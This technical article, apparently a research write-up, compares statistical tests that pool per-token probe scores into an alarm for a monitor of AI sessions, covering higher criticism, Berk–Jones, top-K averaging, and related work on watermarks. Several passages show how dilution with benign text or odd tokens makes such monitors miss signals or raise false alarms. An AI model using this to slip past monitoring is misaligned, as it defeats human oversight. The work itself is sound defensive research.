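The count does fairly well because whoever chose its cut-off already knew the answer. Higher criticism tries every cut-off, so it needs a larger excess at any one of them. In simulations at 125,000 tokens, Donoho and Jin found that it needs an excess of about 4 standard deviations to keep false positives at 1%. The expected excess here is at most 2.1 at any cut-off, so higher criticism will usually miss the signal too. The likelihood ratio shows that much of the evidence is present, but a test designed without knowledge of the signal cannot use it at this τ. With τ back at 2.5, the expected excess is more than 5 and higher criticism will usually succeed.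 For 150 signal tokens, the practical limit on τ is therefore between 2 and 2.5, nearly twice the theoretical limit.

Convergence is slow because the exponents are small. With 150 signal tokens at τ = 2, E is 0.11, and 100,000 to the power 0.11 is about 3.5. Doubling the excess at the same β and r would require a context nearly 600 times longer.

Donoho and Jin acknowledged in 2004 that the required sample sizes "can become enormous". They calculated the excess for √N signals with r = 0.05, which is above the boundary of zero at β = 1/2. The excess was 1.6 standard deviations at a million observations and 2.3 at ten billion. Even 2.3 is below 2.5, which is roughly what the theory predicts higher criticism would reach by chance with ten billion observations.

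In their successful demonstration, they hid 1,000 signals of strength about 2 among a million observations, and higher criticism separated data with signals from data without them well in 100 repetitions. The signal fraction, 0.1%, is lower than the 0.15% of case B, but the numbers are more favourable overall because the excess at any given cut-off is proportional to m/√N, which is 1 in their simulation and 0.47 in case B. The boundary is useful for comparing kinds of signal and ruling out hopeless ones, but to find out how often a monitor would catch a particular signal, a developer should simulate contexts of the actual length.

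### Signal tokens that differ from one another

So far every signal token has shifted by the same amount. Cai, Jeng and Jin (2011), in *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures*, let the signal scores have their own standard deviation, σ, around the mean τ. The boundary becomes

r = (2 − σ²)(β − 1/2), for β between 1/2 and 1 − σ²/4,

r = (1 − σ√(1 − β))², for larger β.

If σ² is 2 or more, the second line applies for all β above 1/2, and r is zero wherever σ√(1 − β) is at least 1. For the two sparse cases, the faintest detectable mean shift works out as follows:

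| σ | Case A (3 signal tokens) | Case B (150 signal tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.05 |

Extra spread helps because the most extreme scores are the most informative, and a wider curve gives more signal tokens extreme scores. But the figure of 0.05 is far too optimistic for 100,000 tokens. With hardly any mean shift, only about 0.6 of the 150 signal tokens would score above 4, compared with three benign ones. Extra spread does help at larger shifts. At τ = 2, raising σ from 1 to 1.5 increases the expected number of signal tokens above 4 from 3.4 to about 14, which makes a signal that higher criticism would usually miss easy to detect.

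In the dense regime, a difference in spread is itself evidence. If the signal tokens in case C had a σ of 1.2, the variance of the whole context would rise by 0.0088, or about two standard errors, before counting any effect of the shift. To use this increase, the monitor would need an estimate of the benign variance accurate to within a fraction of 1%.

Cai and Wu also treat strengths that vary in other ways. If each signal token's shift is √(2 log N) times a random amount with an upper limit, the boundary is the same as if every signal token had the maximum strength. Only the strongest tokens affect the boundary, provided they make up a fixed share of the signal tokens, however small.

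That proviso matters a lot at real context lengths. Suppose that only 15 of the 150 signal tokens in case B are strong and the rest are negligible. The boundary formula gives 2.5 for 15 signal tokens in a context of 100,000, compared with 1.2 for all 150. The limiting result misses this increase because, in the limit, losing nine-tenths of the signal tokens doesn't change β. A developer should therefore count only the tokens to which the probe responds clearly.

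### Scores that are not normal

The most general result of Cai and Wu needs no normal curve. Take the score that a benign token exceeds with probability N^(−s), and suppose that a signal token is N^(γ(s)) times as likely as a benign one to land there. Under mild conditions, the signal is detectable if β is below

1/2 + the largest value, over all s, of [γ(s) − s + min(s, 1)/2].

For normal scores, γ(s) is 2√(rs) − r, and the formula reproduces the original boundary. For a probe, the formula implies that detectability depends on how strongly signal tokens outnumber benign ones at the most revealing score level. A developer could estimate that ratio from labelled tokens without assuming that scores follow a particular curve, but only over the range of scores that the labelled signal tokens cover.

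Heavier tails can greatly change the faintest detectable shift. Donoho and Jin worked out the boundary for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. Measured in standard deviations, the faintest detectable shift for the three signal tokens of case A doubles from 3.3 to 6.6, so the actual shift of 5 is no longer enough. For the 150 tokens of case B, it drops slightly, from 1.2 to 1.1. Rare signals have to stand out from the most extreme benign scores, which are larger when the tail is heavy, while more numerous signals can be detected at scores nearer the middle of the distribution. The best cut-off also changes, to τ itself. Beyond τ, Laplace signal and benign tokens become rarer at the same rate, so moving the cut-off out to 2τ gains nothing.

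An even heavier tail is a *power-law* tail, such as that of Student's t distribution, where the share of scores above a cut-off falls only as a power of the cut-off. *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Ying, 2018) shows that with such tails, higher criticism misses signals that a *scan statistic* can detect. A scan statistic tests for an unusual number of scores within an interval instead of above a cut-off. This helps because shifted signal scores bunch together around τ, while the benign scores above τ spread over a long range, so a count of everything above a cut-off includes many benign scores far from the signal. Power-law tails in the benign probe scores would undermine the main theoretical argument for higher criticism.

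A monitor might also run several probes and add up their squared scores at each token. The sum follows a chi-squared distribution if the probes are independent and their scores are normal. Donoho and Jin studied this as a model of covert radio transmissions, which slightly raise the energy at a few unknown frequencies. For any fixed number of squares, they found the same detection boundary as for a single normal score. Adding nine uninformative probes to one that works therefore doesn't change the boundary in the limit as the number of tokens grows, but it does make the signal harder to detect at 100,000 tokens. In a context of that length, one benign token is expected to exceed about 20 with one squared score, and about 41 with the sum of ten.

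*Higher criticism* works on one p-value per token, so several scores for a token must first be reduced to a single number. Adding their squares is one way to do this, but it may not be a good one for a given signal. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) points out that, for scores with several dimensions, there may be no reduction that makes higher criticism optimal.

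## What the maximum and the sum can each detect

The two simplest pooling rules take the highest token score or add up all the scores. The maximum can detect a few tokens with a strong signal but misses a faint signal spread over thousands of tokens. The sum can detect that faint signal, but it misses the few strong tokens. Each rule is close to the best possible test for the kind of context it suits, but both fail to use much of the evidence in contexts between those two kinds.

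### The two tests

The *max test* flags a context if its highest score, M, exceeds a critical value. M stays below a level x only if all N scores do, so for independent benign tokens

P(M ≤ x) = Φ(x)^N.

For N = 100,000 and a false positive rate of 5%, the critical value is 4.89. The probability that any one benign token exceeds it is about 5 in 10 million.

The *sum test* uses the standardised sum

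S = (X₁ + … + X_N)/√N.

Under the null, S has a standard normal distribution at every length, so its 5% critical value is 1.645. Comparing the mean score with 1.645/√N (0.0052 at 100,000 tokens) gives the same decision.

If m tokens carry a signal of strength τ, the two tests have these powers, where c is the critical value of the max test:

Max: 1 − Φ(c)^(N−m) · Φ(c − τ)^m

Sum: Φ(mτ/√N − 1.645)

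The table shows the results of these formulas for the three invented contexts. The last two columns show how strong the signal tokens would have to be, if their number stayed the same, for each test to catch 80% of such contexts.

| Case | Max test, power | Sum test, power | τ needed by max test | τ needed by sum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 tokens at τ = 5 | 91% | 6% | 4.6 | 262 |
| B: 150 tokens at τ = 2.5 | 74% | 32% | 2.6 | 5.2 |
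| C: 2,000 tokens at τ = 0.5 | 6% | 94% | 1.7 | 0.4 |

A power of 6% is barely above the false positive rate, so the wrong test is almost worthless in cases A and C.

### Where each test stops working

Signal tokens raise the standardised sum by mτ/√N, which is N^(1/2−β) · √(2r log N) in the notation of the detection boundary. When β is above 1/2, the power of N shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the sum test fails in long contexts for any fixed r.

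Other sums have the same limit. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) studies the sum of squared scores, which statisticians use when signals may raise or lower a score. To detect a single effect among N scores, that test needs the effect to be of order N^(1/4) standard deviations, or about 18 at 100,000 tokens. The max test needs about √(2 log N), or 4.8.

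Donoho and Jin proved that Fisher's test, which adds up −2 log p over all tokens, also fails for β above 1/2. At 100,000 tokens, however, its power in case B is 69%, compared with 32% for the plain sum. Its power is 7% in case A and about 95% in case C. Taking the logarithm of the p-value gives high scores extra weight, which helps with a moderately sparse signal. But Fisher's test needs accurate p-values, whereas the plain sum needs only the benign mean and standard deviation.

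The limit of the max test follows from comparing two maxima. The highest of N benign scores is close to √(2 log N), and the highest of m signal scores is close to τ + √(2 log m). The test succeeds in long contexts if the second is larger. Substituting m = N^(1−β) and τ = √(2r log N) turns this condition into

r > (1 − √(1 − β))².

Donoho and Jin proved that this is the max test's boundary for all β between 1/2 and 1. It matches the detection boundary only when β is at least 3/4, which at 100,000 tokens means about 18 signal tokens or fewer. For the 150 signal tokens of case B, the max test's boundary is τ = 1.63 and the detection boundary is τ = 1.22. Donoho and Jin also found that the max test shares its boundary with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for listing individual signals while limiting the share of false entries. A monitor that flagged a context whenever this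 procedure listed a token would therefore do no better than the max test in the limit.

Heavier tails make the maximum less useful. If token scores follow a Laplace distribution, the max test never reaches the detection boundary. With 150 signal tokens, it needs a shift of about 4.6 standard deviations, while the boundary is at 1.1.

### Dilution and odd tokens

Benign text dilutes the mean. If a context grows tenfold and gains no signal tokens, the shift those tokens cause in the mean falls by a factor of ten. Chance variation in the mean falls only by a factor of √10, so the signal-to-noise ratio drops by about two thirds. In the table, the signal tokens in each case stay fixed while the amount of benign text changes, and both tests are set to a 5% false positive rate at each length.

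| Context length | Case A, max | Case B, max | Case B, sum | Case C, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98% | 99% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 74% | 32% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 77% | 34% | 10% | 26% |

The max test loses power too, but padding hurts it much less in case A than it hurts the sum in case C.

Comparing the mean with the same threshold at every context length works far worse. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on 1,000-token contexts would be 0.052. In case C the mean is only 0.01, and chance shifts it by about 0.003 at 100,000 tokens, so the monitor would almost never flag a context that a sum test with a threshold set for that length catches 94% of the time.

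McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, saw a similar effect in hand-written prompts. They used an *attention probe*, which averages over tokens with learned weights, to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. Putting a request for instructions on harassing people after a request for a Barcelona itinerary could lower the score, so learned weights evidently do not always prevent dilution.

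The maximum has the opposite weakness, since one odd benign token can decide the result. The same probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its classification when the researchers removed the word "emergency". That probe averaged over tokens, so low scores elsewhere could partly offset a high one, but they have no effect on the maximum.

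If even one benign token in a million scores 7 because of some unusual symbol, the false positive rate of the max test at 100,000 tokens rises from 5% to 14%. Raising the critical value above 7 removes these false alarms but cuts the power in case A from 91% to about 7%. One such token moves the standardised sum by only 0.02.

The sum test hardly depends on the shape of the benign tail. If benign scores follow the rescaled t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the sum test's critical value remains 1.645, while the max test's rises from 4.89 to about 22. However, the sum test is sensitive to the benign mean. An error of 0.0052 in that mean would make half of benign contexts of this length trigger an alarm.

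### Averaging the top K scores

Averaging only the K highest scores is a compromise between the maximum (K = 1) and the mean (K = N). *Testing High Dimensional Mean Under Sparsity* (Zhang, 2015) connects a version that sums squared scores to the likelihood-ratio test. If exactly K tokens carry signals of unknown size and position, the best fit places the signals at the K most extreme scores, and the sum of their squares measures how much better it fits than the null.

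The top K scores are dependent even when the tokens are independent, which makes the null distribution of their sum hard to derive. *Detecting weak signals by combining small P-values in genetic association studies* (Vsevolozhskaya, Hu and Zaykin, 2018) explains the dependence in terms of p-values. The K smallest must all fall below the next smallest, so when that one is low, they are all low together. A developer can simulate the null distribution instead. *Adaptive L-statistics for high dimensional test problem* (Ma, Feng and Wang, 2024) shows that, for squared scores, the sum is approximately normal when K is a fixed share of N and follows an extreme-value type of distribution when K stays small. In the paper's simulations, the normal approximation worked from about K = 20.

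The choice of K makes a large difference, as these approximate powers at 100,000 tokens show:

| K | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (maximum) | 91% | 74% | 6% |
| 100 | 42% | over 99% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 14% | over 99% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 91% | 80% |
| 100,000 (mean) | 6% | 32% | 94% |

In case B, averaging the top K scores catches nearly every such context for any K from 100 to 1,000. About 42 of the 150 signal tokens score above 3.09, the level that 100 benign tokens exceed by chance, so the top 100 contains many more high scores than the top 100 of a benign context would. With K = 50,000, the average includes half the context, and the power drops to about 53%.

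Ma and colleagues recommend matching K to the number of signals. When fewer than ten variables carried a signal in their simulations, power peaked with K at or near that number and fell noticeably when K was larger. For denser signals, they derived the same rule from a formula that assumes the test captures the full effect of the K strongest signals. But a faint signal token is usually not among the top K scores. In case C, setting K to the true number of signal tokens, 2,000, gives only about 50% power, compared with 94% for the mean, because just 6% of the signal tokens score as high as the top 2,000 benign tokens. The rule therefore works only when signals are strong enough to stand out from most of the noise.

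### Cut-offs and softmax weights

A developer can also fix a cut-off, rather than the number of scores, and add up whatever exceeds it. The p-value version is the *truncated product*, which multiplies all p-values below a chosen level. *TFisher Tests* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of doing this. *Hard thresholding* adds the full −2 log p of every token that passes the cut-off. *Soft thresholding* adds only the amount by which −2 log p exceeds its value at the cut-off. The paper found soft thresholding optimal or nearly optimal over a wide range of signal fractions and strengths.

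The same comparison with raw scores in case B shows why. Adding the full scores above a cut-off of 2.33, which 1% of benign tokens exceed, gives an excess of 3.2 standard deviations and 93% power. Adding only the part of each score above the cut-off gives an excess of 5.0 standard deviations and over 99% power. Adding full scores, or hard thresholding, means that even a benign token that barely passes adds at least 2.33 to the total, so chance variation in the number of these tokens hides much of the signal.

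Zhang and colleagues also tested two popular cut-offs, a p-value of 0.05 and a p-value equal to the signal fraction, and found that neither was best in general. The best cut-off also depends on the signal strength, and is stricter for stronger signals. This is consistent with the failure of K = 2,000 in case C.

The weight given to the tokens above the cut-off also matters. *Tests alternative to higher criticism for high-dimensional means under sparsity* (2013) compares higher criticism, which counts these tokens, with tests that add their absolute values or their squares. All three tests search over cut-offs. When r is above 2β − 1, adding squares has the most power, followed by adding absolute values. Case B is in that region, with r = 0.27 and 2β − 1 = 0.13.

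*Softmax pooling* has no sharp cut-off. It takes a weighted average of the scores in which token i has a weight proportional to exp(Xᵢ/T). The constant T is the *temperature*. A very high temperature gives nearly equal weights and hence the mean, while a temperature near zero puts almost all the weight on the maximum. For independent normal scores and moderate temperatures, the signal shifts the softmax average by approximately

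(mτ/√N) · exp(τ/T − 1/(2T²)) / √(1 + 1/T²)

standard deviations. The first factor is the shift of the sum test, and the rest is the gain or loss from weighting. In case B, T = 5 gives a shift of 1.9 and a power of 59%, while T = 1 gives 6.2 and a power of over 99%. In case C, T = 1 reduces the power from the sum's 94% to about 70%, because it puts too much weight on high scores that are nearly all benign. Below about T = 0.5, a few tokens dominate the average at this length and the formula no longer holds.

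These temperatures are measured in standard deviations of the benign score. McKenzie and colleagues used a temperature of 5 on raw probe outputs, so their setting could correspond to almost any value on this scale. Copying a temperature from one probe to another without standardising the scores changes the test.

### Choosing between the maximum and the sum

*Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) shows the trade-off in a simulation with 200 variables. The researchers spread a fixed total signal, measured by the sum of its squares, over 1 to 20 of them. As more variables carried the signal, the max test lost power and a sum-type test gained slightly.

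For token scores, the number of signal tokens at which the preference switches is close to √N. If both tests have a false positive rate of 5% and the aim is to catch 80% of misaligned contexts, they need equally strong signals at these points:

| Context length | √N | Signal tokens at which the tests are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | about 110 |
| 100,000 | 316 | about 350 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 1,060 |

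The maximum works better than the sum when there are fewer signal tokens, and worse when there are more. A false positive rate of 1% raises the middle figure to about 390. Only tokens that produce a clear probe response count towards these numbers.

Neither the maximum nor the sum is a good choice for a developer who expects about √N signal tokens. With 350 signal tokens at τ = 1.5 in a context of 100,000 tokens, the maximum has a power of 16% and the sum 51%, while the average of the top 1,000 scores has a power of about 81%.

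## Higher criticism and other adaptive tests

An *adaptive test* works for many signal fractions and strengths without requiring either as an input. The best known is higher criticism (HC). At every cut-off, it compares the number of tokens above the cut-off with the number expected by chance, then keeps the result least likely to arise by chance. HC does very well in contexts like case B, but in cases A and C it does less well than whichever simple test is better.

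### From one cut-off to all of them

The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who introduced it with a story in his 1976 class notes at Princeton. A young psychologist runs 250 tests, finds that 11 are significant at the 5% level, and is delighted. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the gap in standard deviations:

√N · (share significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95).

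Here this gives −0.43, so the 250 tests as a body show nothing. Tukey suggested treating a value of 2 or more as significant.

Donoho and Jin replaced the single 5% level with all levels up to a limit, which they usually set at one half. For token scores, the procedure is:

1. Convert every token score to a p-value.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that p(1) is the smallest.
3. For each i from 1 to N/2, compute √N · (i/N − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i))).
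4. Take the largest of these values as the HC statistic.

Exactly i tokens have a p-value of p(i) or less, and we would expect N·p(i) of them by chance, so step 3 gives the excess in standard deviations. In case B, the excess is about 4.9 standard deviations at a score of 3.5. Sorting is the slowest step. It takes time that grows as N log N, which is negligible next to the time needed to run the language model.

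This search is why HC succeeds everywhere above the detection boundary. There, the excess at the best cut-off grows as a positive power of N, and HC is at least as large as that excess. Without a signal, HC grows only like √(2 log log N), which is 2.2 at 100,000 tokens and 2.3 at a million. HC can therefore detect the signal when N is large enough, even if nobody knows the best cut-off. *Large-Scale inference with block structure* (Kou and Walther, 2019) notes that HC also reaches the boundary in the dense regime, where more than √N tokens carry the signal.

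Donoho and Jin warn against estimating ε and τ from the context and using the estimates in the likelihood-ratio test, because the maximised likelihood ratio tends to infinity even when there is no signal.

### Why the smallest p-values cause trouble

The formula in step 3 treats every count as roughly normal, which fails when the expected count is far below one. Under the null, the smallest of N p-values is about E/N, where E is an exponential random variable with mean 1. The first term of HC is then about 1/√E − √E. E is below 0.01 in about 1% of benign contexts, making this term about 10 or more.

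Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a trimmed version, HC⁺, which skips every cut-off where p(i) is below 1/N. Tokens with smaller p-values still add to the count at later cut-offs. Their simulations with 125,000 p-values show how much this changes the critical values:

| False positive rate | Original HC | Trimmed HC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 3.30 |
| 1% | 9.92 | 3.99 |
| 0.1% | 31.49 | 4.98 |

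The critical values hardly depend on context length. For the trimmed version at a 5% false positive rate, the critical value is 3.17 at 1,000 tokens and 3.30 at 125,000, so one simulated table covers most contexts. For the original version, simulation is safer than the textbook formula. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, found that a formula meant to give 5% false positives gave 18% at 100,000 observations.

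At strict false positive rates, the original version of higher criticism is little more than a max test. With 100,000 tokens and a 1% false positive rate, a single token scoring 5.2, the max test's critical value, is enough to trigger it. It also depends on p-values near 1 in 10 million, which few developers have enough benign text to estimate.

### The three cases and the price of adapting

The table shows the power of each test at 100,000 tokens with a 5% false positive rate, with the power at a 1% rate in brackets. The HC figures are calculated under the normal model and are accurate to about five percentage points.

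| Test | Case A: 3 tokens at τ = 5 | Case B: 150 tokens at τ = 2.5 | Case C: 2,000 tokens at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 91% (81%) | 74% (41%) | 6% (1%) |
| Original HC | 91% (82%) | 95% (60%) | 15% (1%) |
| Trimmed HC | 25% (13%) | over 95% (95%) | 65% (40%) |
| Sum | 6% (1%) | 32% (13%) | 94% (80%) |

Trimmed HC usually misses case A because it discards the cut-offs at which the signal is clear. The highest cut-off it can use is a score of 4.26, which one benign token is expected to exceed. On average, 2.3 of the three signal tokens also exceed it, but this excess is below even the 5% critical value of 3.30.

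In case C, the expected excess peaks at 2.6, at a score of about 0.75. By chance, the count often exceeds 3.30 at some cut-off, but it reaches 3.99 less than half the time. The sum test gets more evidence from the same tokens because it uses the size of every score, including those below zero.

Searching over cut-offs raises the critical value. If a developer knew in advance that 3.5 was a good cut-off, the monitor could raise an alarm when 36 tokens exceeded it, at a 1% false positive rate. Trimmed HC needs 43, because it also has to allow for chance excesses at all the other cut-offs. In the theory, this allowance is the √(2 log log N) term, which becomes irrelevant as N grows, but at 100,000 tokens it determines whether the monitor catches many of the fainter signals.

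### Berk–Jones and its relatives

The *Berk–Jones* test searches the same cut-offs but measures surprise differently. For each i where p(i) is below i/N, it computes

i · log(i / (N·p(i))) + (N − i) · log((1 − i/N) / (1 − p(i)))

and keeps the largest value. This is the log-likelihood ratio for whether the true share of p-values below p(i) is i/N instead of p(i). Under the null, its tail falls off exponentially at every cut-off, so the smallest p-values can stay in without dominating the rest.

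HC and Berk–Jones both belong to the *φ-divergence family*. Write u for i/N and v for p(i). For a chosen number s, the test keeps the largest value of N·K_s(u, v) over the cut-offs where u exceeds v, with

K_s(u, v) = [1 − u^s · v^(1−s) − (1 − u)^s · (1 − v)^(1−s)] / (s(1 − s)).

Setting s = 2 gives half the square of HC, and letting s approach 1 gives Berk–Jones. Kou and Walther report that every test in the family with s from −1 to 2 reaches the detection boundary, so the choice among these tests has to be based on how they perform at realistic lengths.

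Donoho and Jin thought HC better than Berk–Jones "in important ways", but later comparisons are less favourable to it. Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher criticism: p-values and criticism*, found that Berk–Jones statistics had more power over a broad range of sample sizes. Walther compared Berk–Jones with the original HC on 10,000 and a million observations, with signals somewhat above the boundary. HC did better when β was above about 0.75, and Berk–Jones when it was lower. The gap between them was larger than the gain from having 100 times as many observations, although both tests are optimal in the limit.

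The three cases fit this pattern. By the same kind of calculation as in the table, Berk–Jones catches about 80% of case A, over 95% of case B and about 70% of case C at a 5% false positive rate. At a 1% rate, it catches about 70%, 95% and 55%. It has somewhat less power than the original HC in case A, but clearly more than the trimmed version in cases A and C. Berk–Jones looks like the better default for a monitor that will run only one adaptive test. Its critical values are also easier to get, since Walther found that a formula meant to give 5% false positives gave 6.2% at 100,000 observations.

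Walther's own proposal, the *average likelihood ratio*, averages over cut-offs instead of taking the maximum. Let LR(i) be the exponential of the Berk–Jones quantity at cut-off i, or 1 if p(i) is not below i/N. The statistic is

½ · LR(1) + ½ · Σ LR(i) / (i · log(N/3)), summed over i from 2 to N/2.

Half the weight goes to the smallest p-value, which carries most of the evidence when signals are very sparse. The weights 1/i spread the other half evenly over orders of magnitude, so the cut-offs passed by 10 to 100 tokens together count as much as those passed by 1,000 to 10,000. In Walther's simulations, this test matched HC for very sparse signals and Berk–Jones for less sparse ones. With 100,000 tokens and a 5% false positive rate, a single token triggers the test at a score of about 5.0, compared with 5.4 for Berk–Jones and 4.9 for the max test.

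All these tests treat every token as equally informative. *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* (Chan, 2023) studies data in which some measurements can reveal a smaller effect than others. When comparing word counts in two texts, for example, common words are more informative than rare ones. Ordinary HC is not optimal for such data. Chan restored optimality by computing HC on only the more informative measurements, trying several definitions of "more informative", and keeping the largest result.

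A probe might likewise detect a concept more clearly at some tokens, for example at the ends of sentences. If all 150 signal tokens in case B fell within 10,000 tokens that the developer had chosen in advance, the excess above 3.5 would rise from 4.9 to about 15.6 standard deviations. The p-values remain valid only if the developer chooses the subset by the tokens' position or type, not by their scores.

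### Running several tests at once

A developer can also run the max test, trimmed HC and the sum test, and flag a context if any of them is positive. To keep the overall false positive rate at or below 5%, the developer sets each test's rate to a third of that, about 1.67%. This *Bonferroni correction* is valid however the tests depend on one another.

| Overall false positive rate | Case A | Case B | Case C |
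|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 85% | over 95% | about 85% |
| 1% | about 70% | over 90% | about 70% |

At a 5% false positive rate, this combination has six to nine percentage points less power than the best single test in cases A and C, and it does not do badly in any of the three cases. The loss is small because dividing the false positive rate by three raises the critical values only a little, from 4.89 to 5.10 for the max test.

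The combination is also as sensitive to odd tokens as the max test, and as sensitive to errors in the benign mean as the sum test. If either problem is likely, the corresponding test should get a smaller share of the false positive rate or be left out.

### Higher criticism on watermarked text

Researchers have already applied HC to language-model tokens to test whether a text came from a particular model. A *watermark* makes this possible by tying the model's choice of words to a secret key. In Scott Aaronson's Gumbel-max watermark, the key assigns a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 to every possible word at every position. The model favours words with high numbers, in a way that leaves its overall word probabilities unchanged. Anyone with the key can look up the number of each word in a finished text, and one minus that number is the word's p-value. If someone replaces a word, the new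 word's number is random again.

An edited watermarked text is a sparse mixture of tokens that still carry the watermark and tokens that don't. Li, Ruan and colleagues worked out the detection boundary for this mixture in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024). Suppose a share N^(−β) of the N tokens still carries the watermark, and the model departs from its most likely word with probability N^(−κ). As N grows, detection is possible if 2β + κ < 1. Rules that add up a fixed function of each token's number need the stricter condition β + κ < 1/2.

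A rough count explains the difference. When one next word is nearly certain, it is chosen whatever random number it is assigned, so it carries almost no watermark. Most of the evidence comes from the roughly N^(1−β−κ) marked tokens where an unlikely word was chosen, and their p-values are around N^(−κ). About N^(1−κ) unmarked tokens have p-values that small, and their number fluctuates by N^((1−κ)/2). The marked tokens exceed this fluctuation when 2β + κ is below 1. A sum over the whole text fluctuates by √N, so it reveals the marked tokens only when β + κ is below 1/2.

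For example, if a text has 100,000 tokens and the model picks something other than its most likely token 1% of the time, κ is 0.4. By these formulas, an adaptive test can detect the marking when about 3% of the tokens are still marked, while a sum-based test needs about 32%.

No test can detect a watermark on fewer than about √N tokens, because vocabulary size limits how strongly one token can indicate a watermark. Normally distributed probe scores have no such limit, so three tokens can be enough if they score high enough.

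Li and colleagues tested members of the φ-divergence family, leaving out the smallest p-values. They used OPT-1.3B, a small model, to continue 1,000 news texts by 400 tokens each, and set the false positive rate at 1%. At a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most probable token, sum-based rules missed about 60% of watermarked texts and the best adaptive test missed about 30%. At higher temperatures, the two kinds of test performed about equally well.

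They also measured what share of a text a person could edit before each test failed. The version equivalent to HC tolerated slightly more editing than the others. When the model recited poems, HC still worked with up to 39.5% of tokens replaced, compared with 38.0% for the best sum-based test.

HC does less well on short texts. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the same pair of boundaries for another watermark and proves that HC reaches the better one. But in the paper's experiments with Phi-3-mini, where detection used an average of 300 to 370 tokens per text, the sum performed best in every configuration. In one configuration, with a tenth of the tokens randomly replaced, the sum detected 83% of the texts and trimmed HC detected 62.5%.

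In their simulations, the change-over occurs at roughly 1,000 tokens. They attribute this to the null distribution of HC, which has a long upper tail even after trimming and so requires a high critical value. The contexts that matter for monitoring are usually much longer, but this problem would affect a monitor that scores a session in short segments.

He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, compared eight tests that measure how far a set of p-values departs from uniform. With the Gumbel-max watermark at a temperature of 0.3, these are the shares of watermarked texts that some of the tests missed:

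| Test | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing watermark detector | 18.5% | 15.1% |
| Truncated test equivalent to HC | 21.0% | 5.7% |
| Chi-squared test on binned p-values | 18.5% | 2.9% |

The HC-type test overtook the existing detectors between 200 and 400 tokens, but the chi-squared test, which compares the number of p-values in each of several equal bins with the number expected, did better still. He et al. attribute part of the advantage to repetition. At low temperatures the models repeat themselves, and repeated passages produce repeated p-values, which make the histogram uneven. Repetition would harm a probe monitor, because benign sessions also contain repeated code and boilerplate, and an uneven histogram there would cause a false alarm.

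### Uniform p-values by design and by estimation

Watermark detection suits HC because its null distribution is known exactly. The pseudorandom numbers are unrelated to what a human writes, so the p-values of human text are uniform and practically independent, whatever the topic. When Li and colleagues checked 5,000 unwatermarked texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, every test's measured rate was between 0.6% and 1.4%. A probe doesn't guarantee uniform, independent p-values, because its null comes from a benign sample and its token scores are not independent. The watermark results therefore show how these tests behave with a correct null, which a probe monitor can only approximate.

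The choice of null can greatly change how significant an HC value appears. Donoho and Jin applied HC to measurements of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients and got 6.1. In simulations with independent normal scores, the probability of such a value was about 5 in 100,000. When they estimated the null by shuffling the real data instead, the probability was about 1 in 100.

For token scores, an error in the null matters most at lenient cut-offs, where the counts are large and the expected fluctuation is a small share of them. Suppose a change of subject raises every benign score in a 100,000-token context by 0.05. At the cut-off that 10% of benign tokens should exceed, this shift alone creates an excess of more than nine standard deviations, so HC would flag practically every such context. At a cut-off of 3.5, the same shift creates an excess of only about one standard deviation.

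A developer can limit this damage by restricting the search to p-values below, say, 0.001 instead of one half. The drift then adds less than two standard deviations at any permitted cut-off. HC still detects case B almost as well, because the best cut-offs for that case are all in the permitted range. It can no longer detect case C, whose expected excess at a p-value of 0.001 is only 0.8. Searching the lenient cut-offs is worthwhile only if the developer knows the benign mean to within about 0.01 standard deviations. Even then, the sum test would detect case C more often.

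## Correlation between tokens

The power figures for the max test, the sum test and higher criticism all assume that benign token scores vary independently, but scores on real text probably don't. The loss of power depends more on how far the correlation extends than on how strong it is. In case C, a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of tokens in a context makes the sum test useless. In case B, a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring tokens that fades within about a dozen tokens reduces the evidence from higher criticism by only about a quarter.

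### Why neighbouring scores move together

Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their preceding text, and the text changes slowly. A paragraph about tax fraud stays on that subject for a hundred tokens or more, and any activation feature that tracks the subject stays high throughout.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the variance in a token's activations could be reconstructed from the activations of earlier tokens. With 500 earlier tokens, the figure reached 80%. Some of this would happen by chance, because 500 vectors span a good part of the activation space, but the correlations were also much more structured than in artificial data with stable statistics.

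*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how the similarity between tokens' activations falls with the distance between them in five open-weight models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The similarity fell more slowly in deeper layers. At large distances it levelled off above zero, because each text has its own average activation, which all its tokens share. The slow decay came from features that stay active over many consecutive tokens. Removing one such feature reduced the similarity within its active stretch by 3% to 13%, compared with less than 1% for a short-lived feature.

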